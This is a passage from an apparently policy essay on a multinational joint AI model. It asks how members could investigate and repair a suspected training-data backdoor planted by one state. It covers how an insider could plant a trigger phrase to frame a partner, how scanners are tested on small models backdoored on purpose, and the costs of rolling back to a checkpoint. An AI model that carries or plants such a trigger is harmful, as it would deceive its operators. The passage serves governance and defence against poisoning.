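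A could even plant the evidence by having an insider train the model to favour E after a certain phrase and then "discovering" the phrase. Signed data and exchanged hashes would make it harder to blame E for the poisoned documents. The project should also ask how A found the phrase, since hardly anyone finds a rare trigger by luck. That won't always settle the matter, because an honest accuser may have learned of the trigger from a spy and be unable to say so.

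Punishing every accusation that nobody can prove would be a mistake. Real tampering is very hard to prove, so honest members would keep quiet too. It would be better to reserve penalties for fabricated evidence and concealed test results.

### An inquiry agreed in advance

Once someone is under suspicion, every proposal for an inquiry looks like an attempt to help or harm the suspect. The members should therefore agree on the procedure before training starts, when none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

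The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on members to request inspections. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the convention's executive council can block it. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 28 years, probably in part because doing so amounts to a public accusation. International inspectors carried out thousands of routine inspections over the same period. A joint project could make its inquiries routine too, by opening one automatically after any alarm above an agreed threshold, and sometimes at random, so that no state has to ask.

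Air accident investigations are a good model for who should take part in an inquiry into suspected tampering. Under international rules, the country where the crash happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can send representatives. The investigation's purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

Even this arrangement can end in disagreement. After an EgyptAir flight crashed off the American coast in 1999, Egypt let US investigators take the lead. They concluded that the relief first officer's actions at the controls had caused the crash, but did not determine why he took them. Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault.

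For a joint model, the inquiry could work like this:

1. After an alarm, the project freezes its logs, hashes and checkpoints so that nobody can destroy evidence, as happened when the damaged part of the Soyuz burned up.
2. A panel with one expert from each state investigates. The accused state's expert sees all the evidence and can publish a dissent, but cannot block the findings.
3. The panel measures the scanner's error rates on small models, some of which it has deliberately backdoored.
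4. It reports what changed in the model, which data or code seems responsible, and how strongly the evidence points to tampering.

On the last point, the panel could just report a number, such as "this result multiplies the odds by nine", and let each government apply it to its own starting estimate. A and B would still disagree about E, but they would know that the disagreement came from their starting estimates, not the test. Scanner results on small models may not carry over to a frontier model, so the panel should give a range rather than a single figure.

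### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The members can agree on a repair without agreeing on whether E is guilty. Suppose an alarm leads them to a suspicious phrase whose effect first appears after step 150,000 of the 200,000-step training run. They could return to the checkpoint at step 150,000, leave out the data that came just after it, and repeat the last quarter of the training. The full run cost $480 million and took 100 days, so this would cost about $120 million and take 25 days.

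Now suppose A and B agree that a real backdoor would do $2 billion of damage. A repair is worth paying for if the chance of tampering is higher than its cost divided by the damage:

| Repair | Cost | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last quarter | $120 million | 6% |
| Repeat all the training | $480 million | 24% |

B, at 8%, and A, at 69%, should both want to repeat the last quarter of training, but only A would pay to repeat all of it. Frequent checkpoints and good records therefore make agreement more likely, because they make the repair cheaper.

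These figures hold only if the repair always works. The poison may have entered the data before its effect became visible, so it would be sensible to restart from a slightly earlier checkpoint. Going back another 5,000 steps would cost only $12 million. But if the poison is spread throughout the data, no late checkpoint is clean. The project would also have to repeat the post-training, and should give that work to different staff, since an insider who tampered with the model once could do it again.

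A state could also use false alarms to delay the project. If one member's accusations repeatedly lead to repairs that remove nothing suspicious, the others might reasonably ask it to help pay for the next repair.

### Leaving

In the Pentagon case, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop doing business with the company. A joint project could give its members a similar right to leave without giving a reason, so that a state wouldn't have to accuse a partner first. The International Space Station agreement lets a partner withdraw with a year's notice.

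A state that can leave with a full refund can threaten to do so whenever it wants a concession, but one that would get nothing back may feel trapped with a model it distrusts. When one of the five states leaves, the other four must each pay 25% more to keep the same budget, so a partial refund spread over several years is probably a reasonable compromise. The departing state may also want a copy of the weights, but if the model has a backdoor, the copy will have it too.

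States can also withdraw from only part of the arrangement. Before its full 5G ban, Britain planned to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks and let it supply some of the rest. State A could likewise stay in the project and use the joint model for medical research and tax forms, but have its diplomats use a different model, even a worse one, to prepare for the border talks with E.
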